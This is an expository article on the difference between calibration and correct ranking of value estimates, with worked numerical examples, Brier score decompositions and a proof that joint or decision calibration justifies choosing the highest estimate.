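# Calibration and the ranking of actions: when a value estimate can be trusted to guide a choice

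## What does it mean for a value estimate to be calibrated, and what does it mean for it to rank actions correctly?

A value estimate is a prediction of how well things will go in the long run after a given action. A chess program can estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, and a clinician can estimate the chance of recovery under each treatment. Value estimates are central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Many of these systems include a critic, a trained model whose value estimates are used to help train or steer another model.

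A value estimate is calibrated if its numbers match average outcomes, so that actions with an estimate of 0.6 succeed about 60% of the time. It ranks actions correctly if better actions get higher estimates. A hospital planning its beds mostly needs calibration, while a doctor choosing a treatment for one patient mostly needs correct ranking. The exact definitions of both use the true value of an action.

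### The true value of an action

A state is the situation in which someone makes a decision, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, work with software agents that carry out household tasks in a text environment, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it completes the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, so value here is the chance of eventual success. For a policy π they define:

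- Q(s,a), the chance of success if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on;
- V(s), the chance of success if the agent follows π from state s straight away, which equals the average of Q(s,a) over the actions π would pick there;
- A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the advantage of an action, or how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state.

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) uses more general definitions, which replace the chance of success with the expected sum of future rewards, where each reward is multiplied by γ for each step of delay. If γ = 1 and the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, this expected sum is the probability of success.

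A state might have three actions, X, Y and Z, with true values of 0.62, 0.58 and 0.30. If the policy picks each of them a third of the time, V(s) is 0.50 and the advantages are +0.12, +0.08 and −0.20. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities. They also rank the actions in the same order as Q, because each advantage is Q minus the same V(s).

All of these quantities depend on what the agent does afterwards. Picking up a dirty plate has a high value if the agent will then wash it, and a value near zero if the agent will put it away dirty. Learning to use the sink therefore changes the value of picking up the plate, and can change which of two earlier actions is better, even though nothing in the kitchen has changed. A claim that a value estimate is right is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the policy the agent will follow afterwards.

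### Calibration

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. If a forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on 60% of those days. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, write the requirement as m = q·n, where n is the number of days with forecast q and m the number of those days on which it rained. For value estimates the same condition reads

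E[Q | estimate = v] = v for every v.

A value estimate is marginally calibrated if, among all the cases that receive the estimate v, the average true value is v. Nobody observes the true value Q directly, but the average eventual outcome can stand in for it, provided that the agent took the action in question and then followed the stated policy. Marginal calibration checks one estimate at a time, while joint calibration, a stricter version, checks the full list of estimates in a decision. The vocabulary varies between fields. In Gneiting and Resin (2021), *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, a "marginally calibrated" forecast only has to match the overall frequencies of outcomes, which is a much weaker requirement.

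Gneiting and Resin also formally define the reliability diagram, the usual way to show calibration. The diagram plots each estimate on the horizontal axis and the average outcome among cases with that estimate on the vertical axis. If the estimator is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the estimates are too high. In real data, few cases share the same estimate, so analysts group nearby estimates into bins. A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by the number of cases. In an example from Hu and Wu, half the forecasts are 0.4 and half are 0.6, while the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8, so the error is 0.2. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, points out that the calculated error changes with the number and width of the bins.

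When outcomes are many steps away, van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a check that needs only one step of data. Across states with the same value estimate, the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the following state should average to that value. They describe this as a minimal requirement, not a guarantee of accuracy, because errors on individual states can cancel out among states with the same estimate.

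### Small errors and unbiased estimates are different properties

The same cancellation can happen in ordinary calibration. Suppose half of all cases have a true value of 0.9 and half have a true value of 0.1, and an estimator always returns 0.5. Its estimates are perfectly calibrated, but each one is off by 0.4. Simeone makes the general point by comparing a predictor that gives the true probabilities given everything observed with one that always gives the overall base rate. Both are calibrated, but only the first is informative. By contrast, an estimator that is always 0.03 too high is miscalibrated even though its errors are small.

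Gneiting and Resin split the mean squared error of a forecast into miscalibration, minus discrimination (how much the average outcome varies with the forecast), plus the uncertainty in the outcomes themselves. In one of their examples, the outcome is the sum of a random quantity μ and independent noise, each with variance 1. Forecasting μ gives a mean squared error of 1, and always forecasting the overall average gives an error of 2. Both forecasts have zero miscalibration, so the whole difference comes from discrimination. Explained variance, the share of the variation in outcomes that an estimate accounts for, is 0.5 for the first forecast and 0 for the second. The first forecast's remaining error comes from noise that no forecaster could predict, so a moderate explained variance does not by itself mean that an estimator is poor.

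Unbiasedness is easy to confuse with calibration because both mean that errors average out. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (2021) gives the usual definition of an unbiased estimator as one whose expected value equals the true value. That expected value is an average over the estimates that could arise for one fixed true value, whereas calibration concerns the average true value among cases that receive the same estimate.

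An unbiased estimator can still be miscalibrated. Suppose the true value is 0.4 or 0.6, equally often, and the estimator adds an error of +0.1 or −0.1, equally often for either true value. The estimator is unbiased because the errors average to zero in both cases. But it is miscalibrated, because an estimate of 0.7 occurs only when the true value is 0.6, and an estimate of 0.3 only when it is 0.4. Changing 0.7 to 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.4 makes the estimator calibrated but biased. When the true value is 0.6, the new estimates are 0.5 or 0.6, which average 0.55.

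Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, describe the same contrast using a scatter diagram of perceived against true probabilities. The regression line for predicting true from perceived probabilities lies on the diagonal when the estimates are calibrated, and the line for predicting perceived from true probabilities lies on it when they are unbiased. They add that the two lines nearly coincide when the errors are small. In the example above, the errors are as large as the spread of the true values, which is why the two properties differ so much.

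*Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference* (2026) shows that predictions from standard least-squares regression are unbiased given the inputs but shrink towards the average, so they understate high outcomes and overstate low ones. It proposes a correction that makes the errors average to zero for each true outcome. Although the title uses the word "calibrated", this condition is like unbiasedness in that it fixes the true outcome and averages over the estimates.

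### Measures of order

Ranking accuracy has two main forms. Pairwise accuracy is the share of action pairs in which the better action has the higher estimate, counting only pairs from the same state whose true values differ. Tied estimates usually count as half correct, so guessing scores 50%. Top-choice accuracy is how often the action with the highest estimate also has the highest true value. *VinePPO* (2024) applies a top-choice test to language models that reason in steps. It samples five possible next steps from the same state and checks whether the step with the highest predicted value also has the highest true value.

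Both tests need true values for actions that the system would not normally have taken. Gao and colleagues approximate these values with rollouts, playing a situation forward to its end. They execute each candidate action, continue three times under the policy, and keep the pairs of actions whose success rates differ. Three continuations give only a coarse estimate of a probability, so some of these pairs will be in the wrong order.

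Regret measures how much value a mistake loses, which neither form of accuracy does. It is the true value of the best available action minus the true value of the action chosen. Aldous and Bruss call the same quantity "cost" and define it as the gain from the best action minus the gain from the action that a mistaken probability leads someone to take. In the three-action decision, choosing Y instead of X has a regret of 0.04 and choosing Z has a regret of 0.32, but top-choice accuracy treats the two mistakes alike. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, and it is the smallest regret a wrong choice can have, here 0.04.

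### Ranking within one decision and across decisions

To guide a choice, a value estimate must correctly rank the actions available in that one decision. Many standard tests don't measure this. A popular score, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Evaluators often compute it over cases pooled from many situations.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a pooled AUROC can mislead. A language model answers two questions ten times each. On the first question, nine answers are correct and all ten get a score of 1. On the second, one answer is correct and all ten get a score of 0. Pooling the answers gives 10 correct and 10 incorrect ones, which form 100 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The score orders 81 pairs correctly, ties on 18 and gets 1 wrong, so the AUROC is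 0.9. Within each question the AUROC is 0.5, because every answer to that question has the same score. The score separates the easy question from the hard one but can't help choose an answer to either.

The decomposition of Q into V and A explains why this happens so easily. Cases from different decisions differ in both V(s), which depends on how favourable the situation is, and A(s,a). The actions in one decision share the same V(s), so the choice among them depends only on their advantages, which are tiny in many situations. Wang and colleagues give the example of a driving game in which steering left or right matters only when a collision is near. An estimator can therefore learn to distinguish good situations from bad ones and score well on a pooled test, yet be poor at ranking the actions within any of them.

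Measurements on language models show a similar pattern, although they concern confidence in answers and not long-run value. Zhou and colleagues tested five models with four certainty scores. In every combination, the score distinguished between questions better than it distinguished correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The method may explain some of that difference, since the comparison between questions uses scores averaged over many answers, which reduces noise.

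In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of extracting a confidence score from a model. The method with the lowest calibration error, 0.005, gave the correct answer a higher score than an incorrect answer to the same question in only 52.2% of pairs. The method that ranked answers best did so in 62.3% of pairs, with a calibration error of 0.030. Four methods are too few to establish a general relationship, but they show that ranking within each question has to be tested separately, even when calibration is good.

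### One decision, two sets of estimates

In the decision with true values 0.62, 0.58 and 0.30, a small error in the estimates can change the choice, while a much larger one can leave it unchanged. The table gives three possible sets of estimates and the choice that each produces.

| Estimates for X, Y, Z | Largest error | Pairs in the right order | Action chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59, 0.61, 0.30 | 0.03 | 2 of 3 | Y | 0.04 |
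| 0.92, 0.88, 0.60 | 0.30 | 3 of 3 | X | 0 |
| 0.62, 0.30, 0.58 | 0.28 | 2 of 3 | X | 0 |

The estimates in the first set are all within 0.03 of the true values, but they rank the wrong action first. The errors on X and Y are in opposite directions and add up to 0.06, which is more than the 0.04 difference between the two actions' true values. In the second set, every estimate is too high by 0.30, but the ranking is still correct because the error is the same for all three actions. The third set ranks Y and Z in the wrong order, which lowers its pairwise accuracy but doesn't affect someone who takes only the top action.

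Calibration is a property of many cases, so it can't be judged from this example alone. An estimate of 0.92 is calibrated if the true values average 0.92 across all the occasions on which the estimator returns it. If there are nine other such occasions, with an average true value of about 0.953, then the ten cases together average 0.92 and the estimator is calibrated at that value, even though its estimate for X is 0.30 too high. The small errors in the first set could likewise come from an estimator that is calibrated or from one that is not.

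An estimator may also have one property without the other over many cases. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that calibration and the ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones are logically independent, although its argument concerns separate predictions, not rival actions in one decision. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) observes that in complicated tasks a learned value function can capture the relative order of the actions even when its absolute values are hardly accurate. Someone who has to choose still needs to know whether an estimator can be calibrated over all its cases and yet put the actions within a decision in the wrong order, and whether it can get the order right in decision after decision with miscalibrated values.

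## How can a calibrated estimate rank the options wrongly?

The simplest calibrated estimator gives every case the overall average, so it can't rank them. If 40% of the patients on a ward develop sepsis, a model that gives each of them a 40% risk doesn't help a doctor decide which patient to treat first. As Simeone notes, an action based on such an estimate can't adapt to the individual case. A chess program that returned its average chance of winning for every legal move would have the same defect, because all the moves would tie.

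*Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) describes calibration as a minimal property. A calibrated predictor need not be any more accurate than a constant one, which gives every action the same estimate. Someone who breaks those ties at random does as well as chance. Calibrated estimates can also lead to choices that are worse than chance, by giving the worse action the higher estimate in every decision.

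### Three calibrated models and one miscalibrated one

*What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a 2026 post from the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, compares several models that differ in how well they sort cases. In its example, an image classifier labels half of its images correctly, and a separate confidence model estimates the chance that each label is right. The system keeps a label if the confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains, for instance by passing the image to a human expert.

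When half of a system's image labels are correct, three confidence models can all be perfectly calibrated but differ in how well they separate correct labels from wrong ones. The first returns 0.5 for every image, so no threshold can separate them. The second returns 0.6 for half of the images, where 60% of the labels are correct, and 0.4 for the other half, where 40% are. With a threshold of 0.5, the system keeps labels that are 60% accurate. The third divides the images differently, returning 0.8 for a half with 80% accuracy and 0.2 for a half with 20% accuracy, so the same threshold keeps labels that are 80% accurate.

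The post then changes the 0.8 to 0.9 and the 0.2 to 0.7, without changing which images are in which half. The new model is badly overconfident, but with a threshold of 0.8 the system keeps the same images as before, with the same 80% accuracy. The miscalibration only causes trouble when someone relies on the numbers to set the threshold. A user who wants 80% accuracy would keep every image, since 0.9 and 0.7 average 0.8, but would get 50% accuracy.

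The post makes the same point about a bank that uses predicted default risks to decide who gets a loan. Calibrated predictions that can't separate the customers who will default from the rest let the bank estimate its profit reliably, but don't help it increase that profit by choosing customers better.

### How the Brier score separates calibration from sorting

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Allan Murphy split the score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), and forecasters still use this split:

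Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate the parts, an analyst groups the cases by forecast. Suppose that n of the N cases have the forecast P, that the event happens in a share f of those n cases, and that it happens in a share m of all N cases. Then:

- reliability is the sum of (n/N)(f − P)² over the groups, and is zero for a calibrated forecaster;
- resolution is the sum of (n/N)(f − m)², and is high if the event is much more common in some groups than in others;
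- uncertainty is m(1 − m), which depends only on the outcomes.

For outcomes of 0 or 1, these are the parts that Gneiting and Resin call miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. The name "reliability" is confusing because a higher value means worse calibration.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation that uses three forecasts: the original, a corrected forecast that replaces each value with the observed frequency f in its group, and a constant forecast that always returns the overall frequency m. Reliability is the original forecast's Brier score minus the corrected forecast's, so it measures how much recalibration would help. Resolution is the constant forecast's score minus the corrected forecast's, so it measures how much better than a constant the forecast would be after recalibration. Uncertainty is the constant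 forecast's score.

In the image example, the original forecasts of 0.9 and 0.7 have a Brier score of 0.29. The corrected forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 score 0.16, and the constant forecast scores 0.25. Reliability is therefore 0.29 − 0.16 = 0.13, and resolution is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The table applies the same calculation to all four models. Uncertainty is 0.25 in every row.

| Confidence in each half | Share correct in each half | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Accuracy of kept labels |
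|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 80% |

The overconfident model sorts the images as well as the best model, but it has the worst Brier score, worse even than the constant model's. Someone who looked only at the Brier score would reject it, and calibration error alone doesn't distinguish the other three models.

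Confidence scores from language models can show the same contrast. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports tests of five small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. One confidence score came from a label in the model's output, such as "certain" or "mostly guessing", and another from how far ten sampled answers agreed. On 842 questions with both scores, the label score was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.033 against 0.068 for agreement. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

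The models answered only 28% of these questions correctly, and the stated confidence had a low calibration error largely because it stayed near that base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the stated confidence never exceeded 0.5 after calibration. The evidence for a difference in calibration error is weaker than the evidence for a difference in resolution. In Ghosh and colleagues' preregistered comparison, which used a larger but unmatched set of questions, the calibration errors were statistically indistinguishable.

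### High resolution can come entirely from differences between decisions

Like a pooled AUROC, resolution can be high even if an estimator doesn't separate the options within any decision. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and gives every answer a confidence score equal to the rate for that type of question. The score is perfectly calibrated. If half of the questions are easy, its resolution is 0.2025 out of a possible 0.25, yet all answers to the same question get the same score.

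For calibrated estimates, resolution is the variance of the estimates. It has two components, the variance of the average estimate across decisions and the average variance among the options within a decision. Only the second can affect a choice, and in this example it is zero.

The best-calibrated confidence method may not be the most useful for choosing among answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues had language models answer each question several times, then take a vote weighted by the model's confidence in each answer. With ten answers per question, a vote using the method with the lowest calibration error needed only 10% fewer answers than an unweighted vote of the same accuracy. A vote using the method that best ranked answers to the same question needed 46% fewer.

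Even if the estimates vary within each decision, the worse action may have the higher estimate. Variance is never negative, so its size does not show whether this has happened.

### Calibrated estimates that are wrong in every decision

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two actions, A and B. Conditions are favourable half the time and unfavourable otherwise. Under favourable conditions, the true value of A is 0.9 and that of B is 0.7. Under unfavourable conditions, A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.5. The estimate for A is always 0.6, while the estimate for B is always exact.

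Both estimates are marginally calibrated. A's true value averages (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, which matches its only estimate, and B's estimates match its true value every time. The estimates remain calibrated when the two actions are pooled, because 0.6 occurs only for A, and 0.7 and 0.5 occur only for B. A reliability diagram would have three points, all on the diagonal.

| Conditions | True value of A | True value of B | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Action chosen | Regret |
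|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | B | 0.2 |
| Unfavourable | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | A | 0.2 |

Someone who picks the option with the higher estimate always gets the worse one. The average value received is (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5, the lowest any strategy could give. Choosing at random would give 0.6, as would always choosing A or always choosing B. The best possible choices would give 0.7.

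The estimates also overstate how well the choices will turn out. The chosen actions have estimates of 0.7 and 0.6, so the chooser expects 0.65 on average but gets 0.5. The whole shortfall comes from the occasions when the chooser takes A, which has an estimate of 0.6 but is then worth only 0.3.

### A's estimate leaves out what B's estimate contains

The estimate for B depends on the conditions, but the estimate for A doesn't. Anyone who knew how the example was set up could infer from B's estimate of 0.7 that conditions are favourable and that A is therefore worth 0.9. The action with the lower estimate is always the better one, so the estimates contain enough information for a perfect choice, but ranking the actions by their estimates puts them in the wrong order.

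Calibration doesn't detect the problem because it averages A's true value over all conditions. The chooser takes A only when B's estimate is 0.5, which happens only in unfavourable conditions. Joint calibration, which checks all the estimates together, would rule this out.

A better estimate for one action can therefore make the choice worse. If B's estimate were also its average, 0.6, the two actions would tie and a random choice would give 0.6 on average. Using B's exact values instead removes all error from B's estimates but lowers the average result to 0.5. Deliberately miscalibrating A would bring it back to 0.6, because with any fixed estimate above 0.7, A would always be chosen.

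The reversal happens only if A and B are better under the same conditions and A's value varies more than B's. If B were instead worth 0.5 under favourable conditions and 0.7 under unfavourable ones, the fixed estimate of 0.6 for A would lead to the right choice every time. The same would be true if B varied more than A, for example from 0.95 under favourable conditions to 0.25 under unfavourable ones. The exact averages matter less, because every choice would still be wrong if A's true values and its estimate were all raised or lowered by the same amount, as long as that amount was under 0.1.

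The values of actions in the same decision often rise and fall together because they share the same V(s). If one action's estimate tracks V(s) closely and another's doesn't, part of the gap between the estimates comes from this difference in information, and it can be mistaken for an advantage of one action over the other.

Estimates can have high resolution and still make this kind of error. Suppose half of the decisions are easy and half are hard, and both estimates account for the difference. In the easy decisions, A is worth 0.98 under favourable conditions and 0.86 under unfavourable ones, while B is worth 0.95 and 0.89. In the hard decisions, every value is lower by 0.84. The estimate for A is its average, 0.92 in easy decisions and 0.08 in hard ones, and the estimate for B is exact. If outcomes are available equally often for both actions, the estimates are perfectly calibrated and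 explain about 71% of the variation in outcomes, yet they favour the worse action in every decision. The regret is only 0.03 each time, but a test that pools all the cases would not detect it.

### Why recalibration can't fix the estimate

In machine learning, "grouping loss" is the error that arises when cases with the same estimate have different true probabilities. With squared error, it is the average variance of the true probabilities among such cases. In the two-action example, it is 0.09 for A, whose true probabilities are 0.3 above or below the estimate, and zero for B.

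*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) studies the regret that this variation still causes after a classifier is perfectly calibrated. The decisions depend on whether a probability is above a fixed threshold, and the variation matters most when the calibrated probability is close to that threshold. If A's only alternative were a fixed option worth 0.6, the chooser would lose 0.3 half of the time, whether they always took A or never took it. If the fixed option were worth 0.95, A would never be the better choice, so the variation would cause no loss.

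When A is compared with an alternative whose value is fixed, choosing by A's calibrated estimate falls short of the best result but does no worse than chance. In the two-action example, it does worse than chance because B's value, which acts as the threshold, changes with the conditions.

Recalibration can't remove the variation. It takes the estimate as its only input, so it has to turn 0.6 into the same number under both conditions, and no single number is right for both. *Beyond calibration* (2022) proves more generally that a perfect recalibration leaves the grouping loss unchanged. A correction that merges different estimates into one can increase the loss, because it discards the distinction between them.

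Knowing the correct probability for each individual case would solve the problem in principle, but nobody can check those probabilities directly because, as Collina and colleagues point out, no two patients have exactly the same medical history and no two days have exactly the same weather. An evaluator can only compare predictions with average outcomes over groups of cases, and the true probabilities may still vary within each group.

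Checking calibration within smaller groups can expose errors that an overall check misses. In one of their examples, 50% of patients develop sepsis overall, but the rate is 80% for women and 20% for men. An estimate of 0.5 for every patient is calibrated overall but too low for women and too high for men. Smaller groups also contain less data, which limits how finely calibration can be checked. Jessica Hullman, writing on a Columbia University statistics blog, reports that some researchers in medical risk prediction consider calibration for every combination of patient characteristics unattainable.

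Hullman also describes two equally calibrated predictors of a situation with two dimensions. Each predicts a different dimension perfectly and has no information about the other, so which is more useful depends on the decision. The two-action example has the added difficulty that the chooser compares numbers containing different information as if they were alike.

### A familiar treatment and a new one

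A doctor could face this problem when comparing an established treatment with a new one. Suppose years of data show that the established treatment works for 70% of fit patients and 50% of frail ones. For the new treatment, the doctor knows only that 60% of patients recovered in a trial with equal numbers of fit and frail patients. The new treatment is physically demanding, and its true success rates are 90% for fit patients and 30% for frail ones.

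A doctor comparing these figures would give fit patients the established treatment, since 70% is more than 60%, and frail patients the new one, since 60% is more than 50%. Both groups would receive the treatment that is worse for them, even though every figure the doctor used is accurate. Breaking down the trial results by fitness would correct both choices. The example assumes that the trial assigned treatments at random, because records of treatments that doctors chose for their own patients can mislead in other ways.

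The same thing can happen whenever someone compares a detailed forecast for a familiar plan with a base rate for a novel one. A company might lower its sales forecast for an existing product because the market is weak, but judge a new product by the usual success rate of similar launches. The new product then looks better by comparison, partly because the company adjusted only one of the two figures for the weak market. Launching it would be right if the weak market hurts new products less than existing ones, but the two figures alone can't show whether it does.

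## What does calibration guarantee to someone who picks the highest estimate?

The doctor and the company are each misled by comparing two figures that are individually correct. Joint calibration prevents this by requiring that, among all decisions with the same full list of estimates, each action's average true value equals its estimate. When estimates meet this condition, always picking the action with the highest estimate does at least as well, on average, as any other way of choosing based only on the list. The average true value of the chosen actions also equals their average estimate.

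### The proof

For a single decision, let Q(a) be the true value of action a, v(a) its estimate, and L the full list of estimates. Joint calibration means that

E[Q(a) | L] = v(a) for every action a and every list L.

A rule r maps the list L to an action, r(L). It can use the list in any way, for example by discounting every estimate above 0.9 or by adding a bonus to one action's estimate. The proof has three steps.

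1. Group the decisions by their lists. Within a group the rule always picks the same action, so its average result there is E[Q(r(L)) | L].
2. By joint calibration, this average equals v(r(L)), the estimate of the action picked. Averaging over all the groups gives E[Q(r(L))] = E[v(r(L))].
3. The estimate of the action picked is never above the highest estimate in the list, so E[v(r(L))] ≤ E[max v(a)].

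Step 3 is an equality for the rule that picks the highest estimate, so that rule's average result is E[max v(a)], and no other rule can get more. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the average result of a random rule is an average of the results of non-random ones.

Simeone proves the same result for an agent that receives a probability forecast and uses it to calculate each action's expected utility. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as well known and cites a version from 1997.

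The guarantee weakens gradually if calibration is only approximate. If, for every list, each action's average true value is within 0.03 of its estimate, an action that looks worse than the chosen one can be better by at most 0.06 on average, because the chosen action's estimate can be at most 0.03 too high and the other's at most 0.03 too low. Hu and Wu give a similar bound for forecasts of a single yes-or-no event. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, someone who trusts the forecasts can gain at most twice the expected calibration error from having them recalibrated.

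### Where the proof fails under marginal calibration

Step 2 fails if the estimates are only marginally calibrated. It requires A's estimate to be right on average over the decisions in which the chooser takes A, which marginal calibration doesn't ensure. In the example where the chooser is always wrong, A's estimate is 0.6, but A is worth only 0.3 when the chooser takes it.

Joint recalibration replaces each list with the average true values for that list. The example has only two lists, one for each set of conditions.

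| Conditions | Original estimates for A, B | Value received | Recalibrated estimates for A, B | Value received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.7 (takes B) | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9 (takes A) |
| Unfavourable | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.3 (takes A) | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5 (takes B) |

The chooser goes from always wrong to always right, and the average value rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The chosen estimates now also average 0.7, so there is no disappointment.

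Marginal calibration is enough if the choice of an action depends only on that action's own estimate and the alternative has a known, fixed value. For example, a bank may make a loan whenever the estimated profit is above zero, and refusing a loan always earns nothing. Marginal calibration applies to the loans the bank makes because they are exactly those with estimates above zero.

### What joint calibration does not guarantee

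The theorem compares only rules that use nothing besides the estimates. If both estimates in the example were always 0.6, they would still be jointly calibrated, but the theorem would guarantee an average of only 0.6, while someone who looked at the conditions could get 0.7. Likewise, a doctor with jointly calibrated estimates can do better by noticing something about the patient that the estimates leave out.

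The theorem also doesn't guarantee high ranking accuracy. Suppose A is worth 1.0 in 30% of decisions and 0.2 in the rest, B is always worth 0.4, and the estimator can't tell the two kinds of decision apart. The jointly calibrated estimates are 0.44 for A and 0.40 for B, so the chooser always takes A. Its top-choice accuracy is 30%, lower than the 50% expected from guessing. But A is still the right choice for someone who knows only the estimates. Always taking A gives an average regret of 0.14, against 0.18 for always taking B, because A is better by 0.6 in the 30% of decisions that favor it and worse by only 0.2 in the rest.

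An action's true value depends on the policy followed afterwards. Someone who starts picking the highest estimate at every step changes that policy, so estimates that were calibrated under the old policy may not be calibrated under the new one. The guarantee therefore covers only a change to one decision, with later behaviour held fixed.

### Joint calibration is hard to check

If an analyst sorts each action's estimate into one of ten bins, three actions give 1,000 possible combinations of bins, and ten actions give 10 billion. The analyst needs enough cases in each combination for a reliable average, including outcomes for rarely taken actions. Kiyani and colleagues report that the data needed to calibrate an existing forecaster without harming its accuracy grow exponentially with the number of quantities it forecasts.

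Certifying calibration requires assumptions even for a single quantity. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) adapts an earlier proof that no method can estimate calibration error accurately for every possible distribution of outcomes. When forecasts vary continuously, hardly any two cases share the same forecast, and the true frequency could jump between one forecast and the next. For a forecaster whose values cover a range around 0.5, any estimate of the mean squared calibration error is, in the worst case, off by at least 0.125 on average, whatever the sample size.

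That worst case is extreme. Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure that multiplies the errors of cases with neighbouring forecasts, so it is large only when neighbours tend to err in the same direction. It comes close to the true calibration error if the error changes fairly smoothly from one forecast to the next, which they consider a mild assumption in practice.

### Decision calibration

Someone who picks the highest estimate doesn't need every list of estimates to be right, because step 2 of the proof uses only the average error over the decisions in which the rule picks a given action. Errors on individual lists can cancel out in that average.

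Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turned this idea into a weaker condition called decision calibration. They consider a model that predicts the probabilities of several classes, such as skin diseases, and a hospital that uses them to calculate the expected loss of each treatment. The model is decision calibrated for a set of decision makers if the average loss they calculate from its predictions equals the average loss they incur.

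Kiyani and colleagues use a slightly stronger version, which for value estimates reads

E[Q(b) − v(b) | a has the highest estimate] = 0 for every pair of actions a and b.

Among all the decisions in which the chooser takes a, every estimate must be right on average, including the estimates for the actions not taken. If a's estimate is right on average, the chooser gets the value they expect on average. If the other estimates are right too, the chooser can't gain by always taking another action b in those decisions, because b's average estimate is no higher than a's, and so its average true value is no higher either.

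The always-wrong example violates the condition. When the chooser takes B, the estimate for B is exact but the estimate for A is 0.3 too low, so switching to A would yield a higher value.

Zhao and colleagues show that their version gives similar guarantees, and that an accurate expectation of loss is especially useful when outcomes are learned late or never, as when a hospital can't follow up all its patients. They also show that common weaker forms of calibration protect very few decision makers. Confidence calibration, for instance, concerns only the probability of the most likely class. It is equivalent to decision calibration for people who either name a class or decline to answer at a fixed penalty, so it is little help to a hospital where missing a cancer does far more harm than treating a harmless spot.

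Decision calibration needs much less data than joint calibration because it checks one group of decisions per action, however many different lists of estimates there are. A hospital choosing among three treatments could replace all the forecasts that lead to the same treatment with their average. It would have only three forecasts, all fully calibrated, and make the same decisions as before. Zhao and colleagues prove that the data needed to calibrate a model for every decision maker with a given number of actions grow only polynomially with the numbers of actions and classes.

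Their recalibration method searches for the way to divide the forecasts among the actions that produces the largest average errors. It then shifts the forecasts in each group by that group's average error and repeats the search. In the always-wrong example, one shift would be enough. It would add 0.3 to A's estimate when the chooser takes B and subtract 0.3 when the chooser takes A, which gives the recalibrated estimates in the table above.

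Zhao and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier for skin lesions that was about 90% accurate. In one test, a hospital had to decide whether to treat each patient. Before recalibration, the hospital's true loss was generally much greater than its predicted loss, and afterwards the two almost matched. In another test, with three actions and 500 randomly generated loss functions, the gap between predicted and true losses shrank within about five rounds. The losses themselves fell only slightly, so the main benefit was more accurate predictions of loss. With 1,000 classes of everyday images, the method still reduced the gap, but by less, and it was more prone to overfitting.

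### Acting on partially calibrated forecasts

Decision calibration doesn't ensure that picking the highest estimate is the best way to use the estimates. Suppose B is always worth 0.5, and A's estimate is 0.6 in half of the decisions and 0.8 in the rest. The chooser always takes A, so decision calibration requires only that A is worth 0.7 on average. A might be worth 0.4 when its estimate is 0.6, and 1.0 when its estimate is 0.8. Switching to B whenever A's estimate is 0.6 would then raise the average value from 0.7 to 0.75.

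But A could just as well be worth 0.8 when its estimate is 0.6, and 0.6 when its estimate is 0.8. In that case the same switch would lower the average result to 0.55. Someone who knows only that the estimates are decision calibrated can't tell which case applies.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that picking the highest estimate is the best policy for someone who wants the best worst-case result. Its average result is the same in every situation consistent with decision calibration, 0.7 in this example. In one of those situations, all the estimates are exactly right, and no other rule does better there. Switching to B, for example, would give 0.65. Further calibration doesn't change the advice, and forecasts that are decision calibrated for each of several decision makers can serve all of them at once.

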